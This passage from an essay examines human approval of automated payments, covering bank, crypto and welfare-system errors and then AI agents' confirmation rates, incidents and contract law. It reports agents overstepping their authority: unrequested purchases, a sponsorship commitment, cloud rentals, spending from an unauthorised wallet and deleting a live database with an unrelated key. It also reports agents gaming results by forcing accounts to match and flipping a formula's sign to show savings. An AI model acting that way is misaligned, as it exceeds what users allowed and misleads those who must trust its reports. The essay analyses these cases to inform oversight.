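In April 2024 Citigroup credited a client's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. The mistaken sum was nearly three times the annual output of the United States. One employee entered the payment, and a second employee assigned to check it let it through. A third noticed the error 90 minutes after the payment posted, and the bank reversed it several hours later. No money left the bank. People quoted in the Financial Times' *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81tn in ‘near miss’* (2025) attributed the mistake to an input error and a back-up system with a cumbersome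 interface.

This was a single-item error of the most visible kind, but the person assigned to catch it missed it. One case can't show how often checkers fail. Payments that checkers stop rarely make the news, and Citi doesn't publish a count of them. The best available hint of a wider problem is an internal report, cited by ThinkAdvisor (2025), that listed ten near misses of $1 billion or more at Citi in a single year.

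In another Citi near miss, an employee pasted an account number into the amount field and created a payment of about $6 billion, more than 1,000 times the intended sum. Staff found the error on the next business day. Citi responded by adding preventive measures in line with its efforts to "eliminate manual processes and automate controls", as quoted by The Washington Times (2025). Automation is sensible for errors like these because software can reject an amount that exceeds the client's balance or matches an account number, and it doesn't become less reliable at the end of a long shift.

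Paxos made an even larger error on 15 October 2025. The company issues PYUSD, PayPal's stablecoin, a digital token meant to always be worth one dollar. At 3:12 p.m. it created 300 trillion tokens, according to The Block's *Paxos mistakenly mints $300 trillion PYUSD on Ethereum, citing tech error* (2025). Their face value was more than twice the world's annual output. Paxos destroyed them 22 minutes later, as public blockchain records confirm.

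The company blamed "an internal technical error" and said it had fixed the cause, but did not say what the cause was. DL News reported that the same Paxos wallet had destroyed 300 million tokens a few minutes earlier, and that it created 300 million after reversing the mistake. Paxos therefore probably meant to create 300 million and entered six extra zeros. It is not publicly known whether a person approved the larger figure. Either way, a rule that blocked the creation of tokens without matching dollars in reserve would have stopped the error.

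The tokens never left Paxos's own wallets, and Citi's $81 trillion never left the bank. That explains the clean recoveries better than quick detection does. Citibank found the Revlon error within about 15 hours, but by then the money arguably belonged to the recipients.

### The approval step that Bithumb left out

Bithumb, one of South Korea's two largest cryptocurrency exchanges, ran a promotion with small cash prizes in February 2026. On the evening of the 6th, an employee entering the prizes for 249 customers selected bitcoin instead of won, the Korean currency. Bithumb credited the customers with 620,000 bitcoins, worth roughly 60 trillion won. If the unit was the only mistake, the prizes should have totalled 620,000 won, or about $400.

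Bithumb held only about 42,800 bitcoins, and nearly all belonged to customers. It could credit almost 15 times as many because an exchange records trades in its own database and moves the actual coins later. The software did not compare the payout with the coins available. Some recipients started selling at once, and the price on Bithumb fell sharply within about half an hour.

The Asia Business Daily's *Bithumb's Mistaken Bitcoin Payout Sparks Controversy Over 'Book Entry' Trades* reports that the payout needed only one approval. Bithumb's chief executive, Lee Jae-won, told parliament that the exchange had previously required several approvals but that the requirement "was omitted" during a system upgrade, according to Financial News' *‘60 Trillion Won Ghost Coin Scandal’ Exposes Lax Oversight by Financial Regulators* (2026).

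A second approver would have been more likely to catch this error than any other single error here. Anyone who knew that the promotion offered small cash prizes would have been surprised to see bitcoin on the screen. Citi's $81 trillion error gives some reason for doubt, and nobody has published what Bithumb's approval screen displayed. But the case shows that an approval step can disappear without anyone deciding to remove it. A company that relies on one needs to test after every upgrade that it still stops a payment.

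Bithumb recovered 99.7% of the bitcoins the same day. Customers had sold the other 1,788, and Bithumb covered the shortfall from its own assets. In early February it was still trying to recover the proceeds of about 125 of them, which sellers had withdrawn or spent on other cryptocurrencies. Lee (2026) reports in *Bithumb's bitcoin payout blunder results in $1.6 mil. compensation* that the company later paid about 2.5 billion won ($1.6 million) to users hurt by the price swings.

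An employee of Samsung Securities, a Korean brokerage, made almost the same mistake in 2018 by entering a staff dividend as 1,000 shares instead of 1,000 won per share. The firm credited employees with 2.8 billion shares that didn't exist, and some employees sold theirs. The case was well known in the industry, but eight years later Bithumb's software still accepted the wrong unit.

The Bithumb error led directly to new approval rules. The next day, the exchange promised at least two levels of approval for reward payments and transfers of customers' assets. The regulator then inspected the country's five main exchanges and found that most had weak controls over payments that staff enter by hand. Under its remedies, set out in the Financial Services Commission's *Real-Time Balance Reconciliation and Enhanced Internal Control Required for Virtual Asset Exchanges* (2026), a third party must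 cross-check each payment entry, and larger payments need more senior or multiple approvals.

Besides approvals, the regulator requires exchanges to install software that blocks any payment whose unit or quantity differs from the plan, and to compare their records with their actual holdings every five minutes. Three of the five exchanges had been doing that comparison once a day. Comparing every five minutes can't prevent a wrong credit, but it limits how long customers can trade on it.

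### Robodebt

Systematic errors can do more harm than any of these because no single figure looks absurd. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, the government demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people who had received welfare benefits.

Benefits for unemployed people and students depended on what they earned in each fortnight. The tax office's records gave only totals, usually for a whole year. The scheme divided the total evenly across the fortnights and treated any difference from what people had reported as undeclared income.

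Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, lost the job, and correctly reported no income while claiming benefits for the second half. Averaged over the year's 26 fortnights, the salary comes to A$1,000 a fortnight. The calculation would show A$13,000 of unreported earnings during the months without work, and the department would demand back some or all of the benefits.

The government department responsible had long used tax data to find possible overpayments, but its staff had investigated the discrepancies and could ask employers for payroll records before raising a debt. From July 2016 an online system did most of this work. It prompted people to confirm or correct the tax figure, sometimes with payslips several years old, and generally used the average if they didn't respond. Cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week, by the department's figures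 at the time.

Removing human checks contributed greatly to the scale of the disaster, but it was not the only cause. In the scheme's first year, from July 2015, staff processed the cases by hand and also used averaging when they lacked better information. The old check was useful because it used payroll records, and an employee told to use averaging without them would approve a false debt as readily as the software did.

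The department also had reason to doubt the method from the start, because government lawyers had advised in late 2014 that averaging did not fit the legislation. From 2017, some members of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals ruled against averaged debts. The department didn't appeal, so those rulings had no wider effect, and it kept using the method. In November 2019, in a case brought by Deanna Amato, a former student, the government conceded that a debt based on averaging alone was unlawful.

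The Australian government wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to Justice Bernard Murphy's Federal Court judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth* (2021). In the settlement Murphy approved, the government agreed to refund the money it had collected, drop the remaining debts and pay another A$112 million. In September 2025, it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

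In 2023, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It heard evidence from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts. Holmes recommended a clear legal framework for automated decisions, with a body to audit them and business rules open to independent experts. Those measures address the method, which was at fault. The scheme's first year suggests that requiring an official to approve each debt, though a simpler rule to write, wouldn't have been enough.

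### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan introduced MiDAS, a computer system for unemployment benefits, in October 2013. Until August 2015, it could find people guilty of fraud without any human decision. When a claimant's account differed from an employer's, the system sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account the claimant no longer used. If no answer arrived within about ten days, the system could record fraud automatically. The penalty was up to four times the disputed benefits, plus interest, and the state could collect it from wages and tax refunds.

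According to claimants who later sued, MiDAS made the same mistake as Robodebt over a shorter period, spreading earnings evenly across three months.

Michigan's unemployment agency later reviewed its fraud findings from those two years and published the results in 2017. The results are unusually useful because they separate the cases in which a person took some part from those in which no one did.

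| Fraud findings, October 2013 to August 2015 | Cases | Share found wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Made by the computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Made with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

The error rate was about half as high when people were involved, which is the best evidence in any of these cases that people can improve an automated decision. But the cases weren't assigned at random, so those that reached a person may have differed from the rest. Even if human involvement explains the whole difference, the remaining error rate was too high for accusations of fraud, and people still helped to accuse nearly 10,000 claimants wrongly.

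The agency refunded about $21 million, and the state agreed in 2022 to pay another $20 million to settle a lawsuit. Michigan also added a form of human confirmation to its unemployment law. The agency may no longer find fraud solely because a computer has identified a discrepancy. An employee must first examine the facts and independently decide that the violation was intentional, so clicking to accept the computer's conclusion is not enough. How well this works depends on how much time and evidence the employee has.

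### Water and power bills in Los Angeles

The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power replaced its billing software in September 2013. Hundreds of thousands of customers then received inflated or otherwise inaccurate bills, according to federal prosecutors. Many bills relied on estimated meter readings. The California State Auditor concluded in 2015 that managers had launched the system despite signs that it wasn't ready.

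The fault was systematic, but many of its results were obvious. A household that usually pays $200 knows something is wrong when it receives a bill for several thousand. Staff could have seen this too if the software had held every bill far above the customer's usual amount for review. But with so many bad bills, the queue would soon have been too long for any team to read carefully. Its length would have been the most useful signal, because managers could have seen from it that they needed to stop billing and repair the system.

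In 2015 the utility agreed to credit and refund customers at least $67.5 million. That settlement turned out to be corrupt, because a lawyer working for the city had secretly helped arrange the customers' lawsuit against the utility. The lawyer later pleaded guilty to taking a bribe of nearly $2.2 million. The city's remedies were mainly refunds and software fixes. There is no sign that the city required a person to approve each bill, which would hardly be practical for a utility of that size.

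### What carries over to AI agents

| Case | Type of error | Did a person approve it? | What the approver saw | What caught it | Recovered or repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citibank and Revlon, 2020 | Single-item: $894m sent along with the interest | Yes, three people | The settings, emails about the intended payment, and a warning with no amount | A routine comparison of payments the next morning | About three quarters by December 2022, when the last ten managers settled |
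| Citigroup, 2024 | Single-item: $81tn instead of $280 | Yes, a second employee | Not published | A third employee, after 90 minutes | All of it |
| Paxos, 2025 | Single-item: 300tn tokens created | Not published | Not published | Paxos, within 22 minutes | All tokens destroyed |
| Bithumb, 2026 | Single-item: wrong unit, applied to 249 accounts | Yes, one approval | Not published | Not published; the price fell within half an hour | 99.7% of the coins the same day |
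| Robodebt, 2015–19 | Systematic: averaged income | By staff in the first year, then mostly not | Tax totals, often without payroll records | Recipients, their lawyers and tribunals | Government agreed to refund A$751m and pay compensation |
| MiDAS, 2013–15 | Systematic: automatic fraud findings | Partly, in about a third of cases | Not published | Claimants' challenges and the agency's own review | About $21m refunded, then a $20m settlement |
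| Los Angeles, 2013 | Systematic: inaccurate bills, many of them obviously wrong | Mostly not | Usually no approver | Customers | At least $67.5m in credits and refunds |

The maker at Citibank is the most direct parallel with an AI agent. The maker's emails described the intended payment accurately, and the two people above approved that description, but Flexcube made a different payment. An agent that fills in a payment form can also write a clear, honest summary of what it is about to do while a default setting on the form produces a different result. Someone who approves the summary is checking the agent's intention, so to catch the error they need the amount and the payee from the system that will move the money.

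Adding a second AI model as a checker could repeat the problem of the three approvers, because two copies of the same model are likely to misread an unfamiliar form in the same way. A different model might do better, but checking against an independent record, such as the invoice or the money received, is safer because it doesn't depend on how either model reads the form.

Robodebt and MiDAS are relevant to AI agents for a different reason. Both systems made it easy to accuse people and left those people with the difficult work of proving the accusation wrong. An agent that sends payment demands or disputes invoices for a business could do the same on a smaller scale. The business would approve each demand, but the person receiving it would suffer most of the harm from a mistake. Requiring confirmation gives that person little protection if the approver has no reason to look for errors in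 the business's favour. The agencies in Michigan and Australia had little financial reason to look for such errors.

Agents' errors are also harder to predict than those of these older systems. Averaging always produced the same wrong answer from the same records, so an auditor who understood the rule could find every affected case. A language model may handle 99 similar invoices correctly and misread the next. Such errors are harder to trace to a single cause, but they are less likely to spread unnoticed through every transaction. An agent can also make systematic errors, for instance if its instructions include an outdated tax rate.

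Where the money sits after approval may matter as much as who approved it. Citigroup, Paxos and Bithumb recovered almost everything because nearly all of it was still on their own systems. A business could gain the same advantage by holding an agent's approved payments for a few hours and comparing them with its invoices before release. The delay would be inconvenient for urgent payments, but Citibank's routine comparison found the Revlon error the next morning, and a hold until noon that day would have kept the $894 million in the bank.

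## How often do AI agents make costly mistakes or fail to ask?

The mistakes publicly attributed to AI agents have so far cost far less than Citibank's. An agent can misread the task, for instance by treating a request to compare prices as an order to buy. It can understand the task but make an error in carrying it out, perhaps by entering the wrong amount. It can also do something its user never authorised, without asking first.

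According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028*, a user asked Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, for a price comparison, and it reportedly bought $31.43 of groceries. OpenAI, which had said Operator would ask before any purchase, acknowledged the failure. Operator probably misread the request as well as skipping the confirmation. The two errors may be connected, because an agent that mistakes a question for an instruction to buy may also treat that instruction as permission.

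### The Davos sponsorship

A New York Times report, reprinted in The Star's *AI agents* (2026), describes a more expensive case. Sebastian Heyneman, the founder of a tiny San Francisco start-up, wanted to speak at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos. One evening in January he asked his AI agent, Tasklet, to arrange it, and went to bed. Overnight the agent found and texted people connected with the event and had a long exchange with a businessman in Switzerland. By morning it had secured a place by agreeing to a corporate sponsorship of 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000).

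When Heyneman told the organisers he couldn't pay, they threatened to bar him from the event. He eventually paid nearly €4,000 (about $4,600) to attend.

The Times reports that the agreement went against his original instructions. Andrew Lee, whose company built Tasklet, gives a slightly different explanation in CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?*, saying such problems can arise when a prompt contains conflicting instructions. For example, an instruction to get a speaking slot conflicts with an instruction not to spend much if every slot has a price. Neither report quotes the prompt, so it is unclear whether the agent misread an ambiguous request or went against a clear one.

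In either case, Heyneman could have prevented the problem by reading one message before it went out. The agent made the commitment by text, without needing his credit card, so a confirmation step that covered only payments would have missed it. Lee recommends letting an agent draft emails freely but not send any without checking first. Heyneman would then have woken up to an unsent offer and might have lost the slot to someone who replied sooner. That seems a minor loss compared with a $31,000 commitment he couldn't afford, whether or not it was legally binding.

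### How often agents ask first

Several of OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, give figures for how often its agents stop to ask for confirmation on test tasks where they should. In January 2025, OpenAI tested Operator on 607 tasks covering 20 categories of risky action, and Operator asked 92% of the time.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (July 2025) reports a confirmation rate of 91.0% for Operator's successor. OpenAI calls this an underestimate because many of the apparent failures were scoring errors. The agent did better on critical actions, asking before 100% of financial transactions and 99.9% of high-stakes messages.

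OpenAI changed both the training and the test in March 2026. Until then, it had trained a single confirmation policy into the model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the model now follows a written policy supplied with its instructions, which developers can adapt for their own products. OpenAI can correct its policy quickly when it finds a problem. But a good score under OpenAI's policy doesn't guarantee the same behaviour in a product whose developer has loosened that policy.

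OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), from April, gives results for four models on the newer test.

| Model | Test published | All relevant actions | Financial transactions | High-stakes messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | January 2025 | 92% | Not reported separately | Not reported separately |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | 91.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | April 2026 | 94% | 100% | 100% |
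| GPT-5.3-Codex | April 2026 | 91% | 99% | 99% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | April 2026 | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 94% | 100% | 98% |

*How often each model asked for confirmation when it should have. In the 2026 rows, the "all relevant actions" column shows the score that OpenAI calls "general confirmation".*

The 2025 and 2026 rows come from different tests, so the rise from 91% to 94% may not be an improvement. Across the tests, the models consistently ask more reliably about money than about other things. The Davos agent's mistake would fall under high-stakes messages, where GPT-5.5 failed to ask about one time in 50.

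Even an agent that scores 100% may sometimes fail to ask. OpenAI doesn't give the number of financial tests, and an agent that fails to ask 1% of the time would still pass 300 tests in a row about one time in 20. The 2026 scores are rounded to two decimal places, so a score reported as perfect could include up to five failures in 1,000.

These tests count only missing confirmations, so an agent that asked before every click would get a perfect score. OpenAI also tracks the opposite fault, listed in the GPT-5.4 card as "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations". Agents may now be starting to ask more questions. OpenAI warns developers that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is more likely to ask when the answer could materially change the result, and may stop when the user expected it to continue.

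OpenAI wanted ChatGPT agent to refuse high-stakes financial tasks, such as transferring money between accounts, rather than ask for confirmation. It refused in 89% of tests, compared with 92% and 98% for two versions of Operator, an older product. The test counted only refusals, so the agent may still have asked for confirmation in some of the remaining 11%.

### Asking and noticing

All these figures measure whether the agent asks for confirmation, not whether the person who answers notices a mistake. In Citibank's case, the software showed a confirmation prompt and the checker clicked "YES".

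OpenAI blurred this distinction in its report on Operator. It wrote that confirmations had reduced the risk from the agent's mistakes by approximately 90%. It gave no calculation, but the figure is close to the 92% of cases in which Operator asked for confirmation. If OpenAI based its estimate on that rate, it assumed that users catch practically every error they are shown. If they caught only half, asking in 92% of cases would remove 46% of the errors.

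OpenAI says it uses confirmations mainly so that users can review and correct an agent's work before it affects the outside world. They also help defend against prompt injection, in which an agent mistakes text on a web page or in an email for an instruction from its user, because a person may spot an action they never requested. However, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of indirect attempts in an internal test, up from 96.23%.

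Anyone who reads the confirmation screen should notice a payment to a stranger caused by prompt injection. An ordinary mistake, such as paying last month's invoice instead of this month's, is harder to spot because the supplier is familiar and the amount is plausible.

### Acting without permission

In several incidents in 2026, AI agents spent money or used accounts without authorization. The reports vary in quality, and some rely on one person's word.

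In May, someone asked an agent to scan DN42, a network on which hobbyists practise running internet infrastructure. Cross (2026) reports in *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* that the agent rented five large servers from AWS, Amazon's cloud computing service, for a job that a server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done. The bill reached $6,531.30 within 24 hours. AWS later reduced it to $1,894, and the operator asked the community for donations to cover the cost. The agent had no spending limit and was not required to get approval.

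*An AI Agent Signed Him Up for AWS Services* (Smith, 2026) describes a similar case with no reported loss. Christian Posta, an executive at the software company Solo.io, asked an agent to fix a problem on his machine. It did, but it also signed him up for AWS services he hadn't requested, and he wasn't sure what else it had touched. *A 23-year-old's AI assistant is now seeking a valuation near Lufthansa's* (Direct Message News, 2026) reports that a consumer assistant called Instinct cancelled a user's flight in the middle of a query and made unauthorised bookings, one of which led to a $200 restaurant no-show fee.

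As in Davos, the agents in these cases could incur costs without making a payment. Renting a server or booking a table looks like an ordinary step in a task, and the bill comes later. A developer who requires confirmation only for the "pay" button will miss actions like these.

Two other agents exceeded their authority when they met an obstacle. On 26 June, an internal OpenAI research model needed tokens to test a cryptocurrency trading app it was updating. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the model failed to get free tokens and paid the fees from a wallet it had no permission to use. The tokens belonged to a test network and had little real value. In April, a coding tool at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, ran into a credential problem. According to *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026),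 the tool found a key to the company's cloud account in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage that held the live database.

Both agents understood their tasks and were trying to finish them, but each had access to something it should not have used. An instruction to ask before spending helps only if the agent follows it when it is stuck, which is also when it has the most reason to look for a workaround.

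An error rate can't be calculated from incidents like these, because nobody knows how many similar tasks went well. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond its intended scope. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

That is a large improvement, but the test was in cybersecurity, which is quite different from paying invoices. OpenAI notes in the system card that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

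A second test is closer to office work. Tenten, a site for developers, reports that in OpenAI's internal test of safety during computer use, the rate of unintended behaviour fell from 22.0% with Sol to 2.4% with Astra. Adding Auto-Review, an automated reviewer that checks actions in place of a person, cut Sol's rate to 4.3% and Astra's to 1.8%. According to the system card, Astra is also significantly less likely than Sol to make unauthorised transactions. If the test scenarios are harder than everyday work, as is usual in safety tests, Astra's everyday rate will be lower than 2.4%. The two models were released a few months apart, so the difference in their results also shows how quickly published rates go out of date.

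### Mistakes in coding, bookkeeping and purchasing

An agent that always asks can still prepare the wrong action. General tests of computer use give only a rough idea of how often this happens. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer tasks, taking roughly 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7%. Astra's score is a poor estimate of how often it makes costly errors, because much of the missing 27.4% may be unfinished work, which wastes time but doesn't send money to the wrong place.

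Some of the familiar numbers on AI errors are out of date, including those for medical coding. In a study published in 2024, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York gave language models the official descriptions of billing codes and asked for the codes. GPT-4 did best, but it gave the exact code only about half the time for procedures and a third of the time for diagnoses under the current coding system. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and a coding tool can look codes up instead of producing them from memory.

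The harder part of coding is deciding whether the patient's record supports a diagnosis. The insurer's audit of maternity charts tested this, but it didn't separate codes proposed by AI from codes chosen by people. Expert coders could measure a fair error rate for today's tools by reviewing a random sample of charts without knowing who or what proposed each code.

Bookkeeping mistakes can accumulate because each month starts from the previous month's balances. Penrose, an accounting start-up, tested this in 2025 by having leading models close the books of a real software company month after month. The best models stayed close to an accountant's figures at first, but diverged from them as earlier errors carried forward. Some also used unrelated transactions to make the accounts match. Newer models may well do better, but an entry in the wrong account in January will still distort the December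 balance unless someone corrects it.

Fortune describes a similar trick at Navan, a travel and expense company. Its cofounder, Ilan Twig, asked an agent to find savings, and it eventually produced a result showing a $500,000 reduction in expenses. Twig was about to use the result when he looked again and saw that the agent had taken a method that earlier gave a negative result and multiplied the formula by minus one. He caught the error because he remembered the previous answer. An approver who saw only the final figure would have had no obvious reason to question it.

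The evidence on purchasing is more anecdotal. In late 2025 an Anthropic agent ran a vending machine at a newspaper's offices for three weeks, choosing stock and setting prices. The Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025) reports that it lost hundreds of dollars and showed "total disregard for profit margins". The Decoder suggests that very long chat histories may have overloaded the agent's working memory and made it stop following its own rules. Anthropic's kiosk began to make a profit after software updates and tighter controls, although its agents still fell for an illegal trade in onion futures. The profit shows that controls can matter as much as the model, but neither trial measured the share of purchases that were wrong.

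Agents can also get an amount badly wrong. According to AI Productivity, a bug caused an agent known as Lobstar Wilde to send about $250,000 instead of $4. A person who saw the amount before the transfer would very probably have stopped it, though Citigroup's second employee let a far larger error through.

Longer tasks are riskier even when one error doesn't cause another. If an agent gets 1% of its steps wrong and never corrects them, the chance of at least one error in a 50-step task is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. This estimate is pessimistic because real agents notice and repair some of their mistakes, but their repairs are unreliable. In OpenAI's April tests on long coding tasks, GPT-5.5 undid its own changes perfectly 52% of the time, up from 18% for GPT-5.4, and preserved the user's work 57% of the time. Bookkeeping differs from coding, but an agent that tries to reverse a batch of wrong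 entries faces much the same problem of separating its own changes from everyone else's.

### What a 1% error rate means

Suppose an agent prepares 1% of its binding actions wrongly and, like GPT-5.3-Codex with financial transactions, fails to ask for confirmation 1% of the time. The consequences depend heavily on how many binding actions the agent takes.

| | 100 actions a month | 100,000 actions a month |
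|---|---|---|
| Wrong actions | 1 a month | 1,000 a month |
| Actions taken without asking | 1 a month | 1,000 a month |
| Wrong actions taken without asking | About 1 every eight years | 10 a month |

*Expected numbers. The last row multiplies the two rates, 0.01 × 0.01, which assumes that the failures are independent.*

At 100 actions a month, a small business owner can expect to see nearly every mistake before it takes effect. There will be about one a month on average, and none in roughly a third of months. At 100,000 actions a month, ten wrong ones go through without anyone having a chance to stop them. If those were supplier payments of about $8,400, the average in Coupa's batches, they would total about $84,000 a month. Another 990 wrong actions would reach an approver, and the damage from those would depend on how many the approver caught.

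The assumption of independence is probably too optimistic. The Operator grocery purchase suggests that the same misunderstanding can cause both the wrong action and the failure to ask. In the worst case, the agent would fail to ask before every wrong action, and the large business would have 1,000 unseen errors a month instead of ten.

An average error rate of 1% can also mask large differences between firms. Suppose one invoice in 100 is in a foreign currency and the agent always misreads those. A firm that buys only from domestic suppliers would see no errors, while an importer might see them on most of its payments. The published average would be wrong for both, so each firm would need to measure the rate on its own invoices.

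## Who is bound, and who pays, when an agent gets it wrong?

When neither an AI agent nor its user catches a wrong action, the user usually bears the loss first in the US, because the law treats software as a tool of whoever uses it. What happens next depends on whether the agent accepted a contract, sent a payment or submitted a healthcare claim. Clicking "approve" on a purchase mostly protects the other party, but careless approval of a healthcare claim can become evidence against the provider.

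### Contracts that nobody read

The main US statute on contracts made by software is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), or UETA, a model law that every state except New York has adopted. It uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that acts without a person reviewing each step. The drafters' example was a carmaker's computer that orders parts from a supplier's computer.

Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if nobody knew what the agents were doing or saw the terms. An agent can also form a contract with a person. Section 9 covers attribution, meaning who an act belongs to. If a company's computer issues an order in the company's name, the order is the company's act, just as if an authorised employee had typed it.

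According to the official comments published with the act, a tool has no will of its own, so the intention to make a contract comes from the "programming and use" of the machine. The drafters foresaw that software might learn from experience and write itself new instructions, and they left the courts to adapt the definition if that happened.

The federal E-SIGN Act also upholds contracts made by electronic agents if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound", but it doesn't define when an action is attributable. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* points out that a dispute may therefore depend on the agent's terms of service and general contract law. This matters most in New York, whose statute doesn't mention electronic agents.

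Hoffman's *Agentic...Zombies?* describes an article in which James Toomey, who teaches contract law at Iowa, argues that two language models exchanging an offer and "You got a deal!" have not made an agreement, because neither means anything by its words, and that courts have no reason to enforce the result. Hoffman accepts much of the theory but doubts that it fits real disputes, in which a supplier may already have shipped the goods. He adds that if "my agent did it, not me" were a defence, businesses would use agents more aggressively and disclaim more of what the agents did.

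Hoffman's argument is stronger in practice. In 2024, Air Canada tried a version of that defence, arguing that its website's chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to compensate a customer to whom the chatbot had wrongly promised a refund.

US contract law therefore does not require human confirmation. The drafters wrote section 14 precisely so that contracts would stand without it.

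### Undoing a mistaken order

Under section 10 of UETA, confirmation mainly benefits the seller. The section's second paragraph lets an individual who makes an error when dealing with another person's electronic agent get out of the resulting order if the agent gave them no chance to prevent or correct the error. The individual must report the mistake promptly on learning of it, return the goods or follow the seller's reasonable instructions, and have gained no benefit from the goods. A seller can't remove this right in its terms and conditions.

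Stern and Greenwood (2025), in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, read the provision broadly. They imagine a shopping agent that buys 100 self-heating mugs instead of one, and suggest that the customer could reverse the purchase if the agent gave no chance to correct the error. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* takes a similar view. Stern and Greenwood also call the legal effect of such errors largely untested.

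The official comments support a narrower reading. They limit the paragraph to human error and send errors by an electronic agent elsewhere, usually to the general law of mistake. Courts don't have to follow the comments, but the text itself refers to an error "made by the individual", so the narrower reading is more convincing. It gives these results for the mugs:

| What went wrong | Can the buyer undo the order under section 10(2)? |
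|---|---|
| The buyer types 100 instead of 1 on the shop's website, which accepts the order at once | Yes, if the buyer reports the error promptly and returns the mugs unused |
| The buyer makes the same error, but the website shows the order and asks for confirmation | No |
| The buyer asks their own agent for one mug and it orders 100 | Probably not, because the agent made the error |
| The buyer mistakenly asks their own agent for 100 | Doubtful, because the buyer made the error in dealing with their own agent, not the shop's |

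A court might treat the shopping agent as belonging to its provider, which would help the buyer in the last row. But it would be odd to make the shop that received the order take back 100 mugs because another company's app lacked a confirmation screen.

The second row shows why sellers have an incentive to add a confirmation screen: it removes the buyer's right to undo the order. Future of Privacy Forum lists confirmation prompts among the ways providers reduce the risk of customers voiding transactions. The act doesn't require the buyer to have read the screen, so one that most people click through protects the seller about as well as one they read, though a court might decide that a confusing screen gave no real opportunity to correct anything.

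The first paragraph of section 10 is more useful to businesses because it also covers machine errors. It applies when both sides have agreed on a security procedure to detect errors. Suppose a supplier agrees with a buyer to telephone to confirm any order above 500 units. The buyer's agent orders 1,000 instead of 100, and the supplier ships them without calling. If the buyer followed the procedure and the call would have revealed the error, the buyer can avoid being bound by the order. This is one of the few rules that could make the other side bear the loss for skipping a confirmation step.

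The law of mistake covers most other errors, but it is hard to use. Stern and Greenwood set out the usual American test for a mistake by one side. The mistake must concern a basic assumption behind the contract and materially hurt the person who made it, who must not have accepted the risk. The other side must also have had reason to know of the mistake, or enforcing the contract must be grossly unfair. A shop has little reason to suspect an order for 100 mugs, since offices buy them in bulk. The mistake is easier to spot in Stern and Greenwood's example of an agent that books a hotel in Paris, France, and leaves a note saying that the guest is coming for a conference in Paris, Texas.

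Even then, the hotel could argue that anyone who uses an AI agent knows it makes mistakes and accepts the risk. That argument will probably weaken as agents improve.

### A trade at 250 times the market price

The best-known decision on a contract that software made by mistake is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and placed most of the routine buy and sell orders on it, using a program that copied prices from other exchanges. In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program, which then lost access to those prices.

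The exchange's software then calculated that two traders could no longer cover their loans and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, from a trading firm called B2C2. Maxime Boonen, one of B2C2's directors, had programmed the firm's software to use a price of 10 bitcoins per ether if it found too few orders. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoins. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoins. At the market price, it would have received about 12.

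Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. The majority held that the contracts were valid and that Quoine had no right to cancel them. Both sides had used deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input. So to decide whether B2C2 had knowingly exploited a mistake, the judges looked at what its programmer, Boonen, knew from when he wrote the program until the trades. They found that he had not set out to exploit a mistake.

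The majority also noted that the parties had chosen not to bargain for "a right to review, confirm or invalidate any ensuing contract", and the court would not give them that right afterwards.

Jonathan Mance, one of the five judges, dissented. According to *Algorithmic Contracts*, an article in the Singapore Law Review, he would have allowed a court to set aside a contract if a reasonable person who knew the circumstances would have seen an obvious and fundamental error.

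His approach would be easier to apply to AI agents. A language model can respond differently to the same request, and the engineers who trained it don't know what a particular user will ask it to buy, so it would be pointless to ask what they knew about a mistaken order for mugs. A court could ask what the user knew instead, but the user wrote a prompt rather than a program, and may have been asleep when the agent made the deal.

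The Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in 2024 by the United Nations commission on trade law, offers a possible solution (UNCITRAL, 2025). It expressly covers systems that don't behave deterministically. It attributes a system's action to the person who uses the system, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. A surprising outcome alone doesn't change who is responsible for the action. But under article 8, the other party can't rely on an action that the user could not reasonably have expected if that party knew or should have known that the user did not expect it.

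Article 8 would probably have helped the two traders in Singapore, since hardly anyone expects to pay 250 times the market price. It would help less if someone's agent bought a plausible but unwanted item. The model law has force only in countries that enact it, and those countries can leave out Article 8. Parties can also agree to exclude the article, which a large seller could do in its standard terms.

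### When an agent clicks "I agree"

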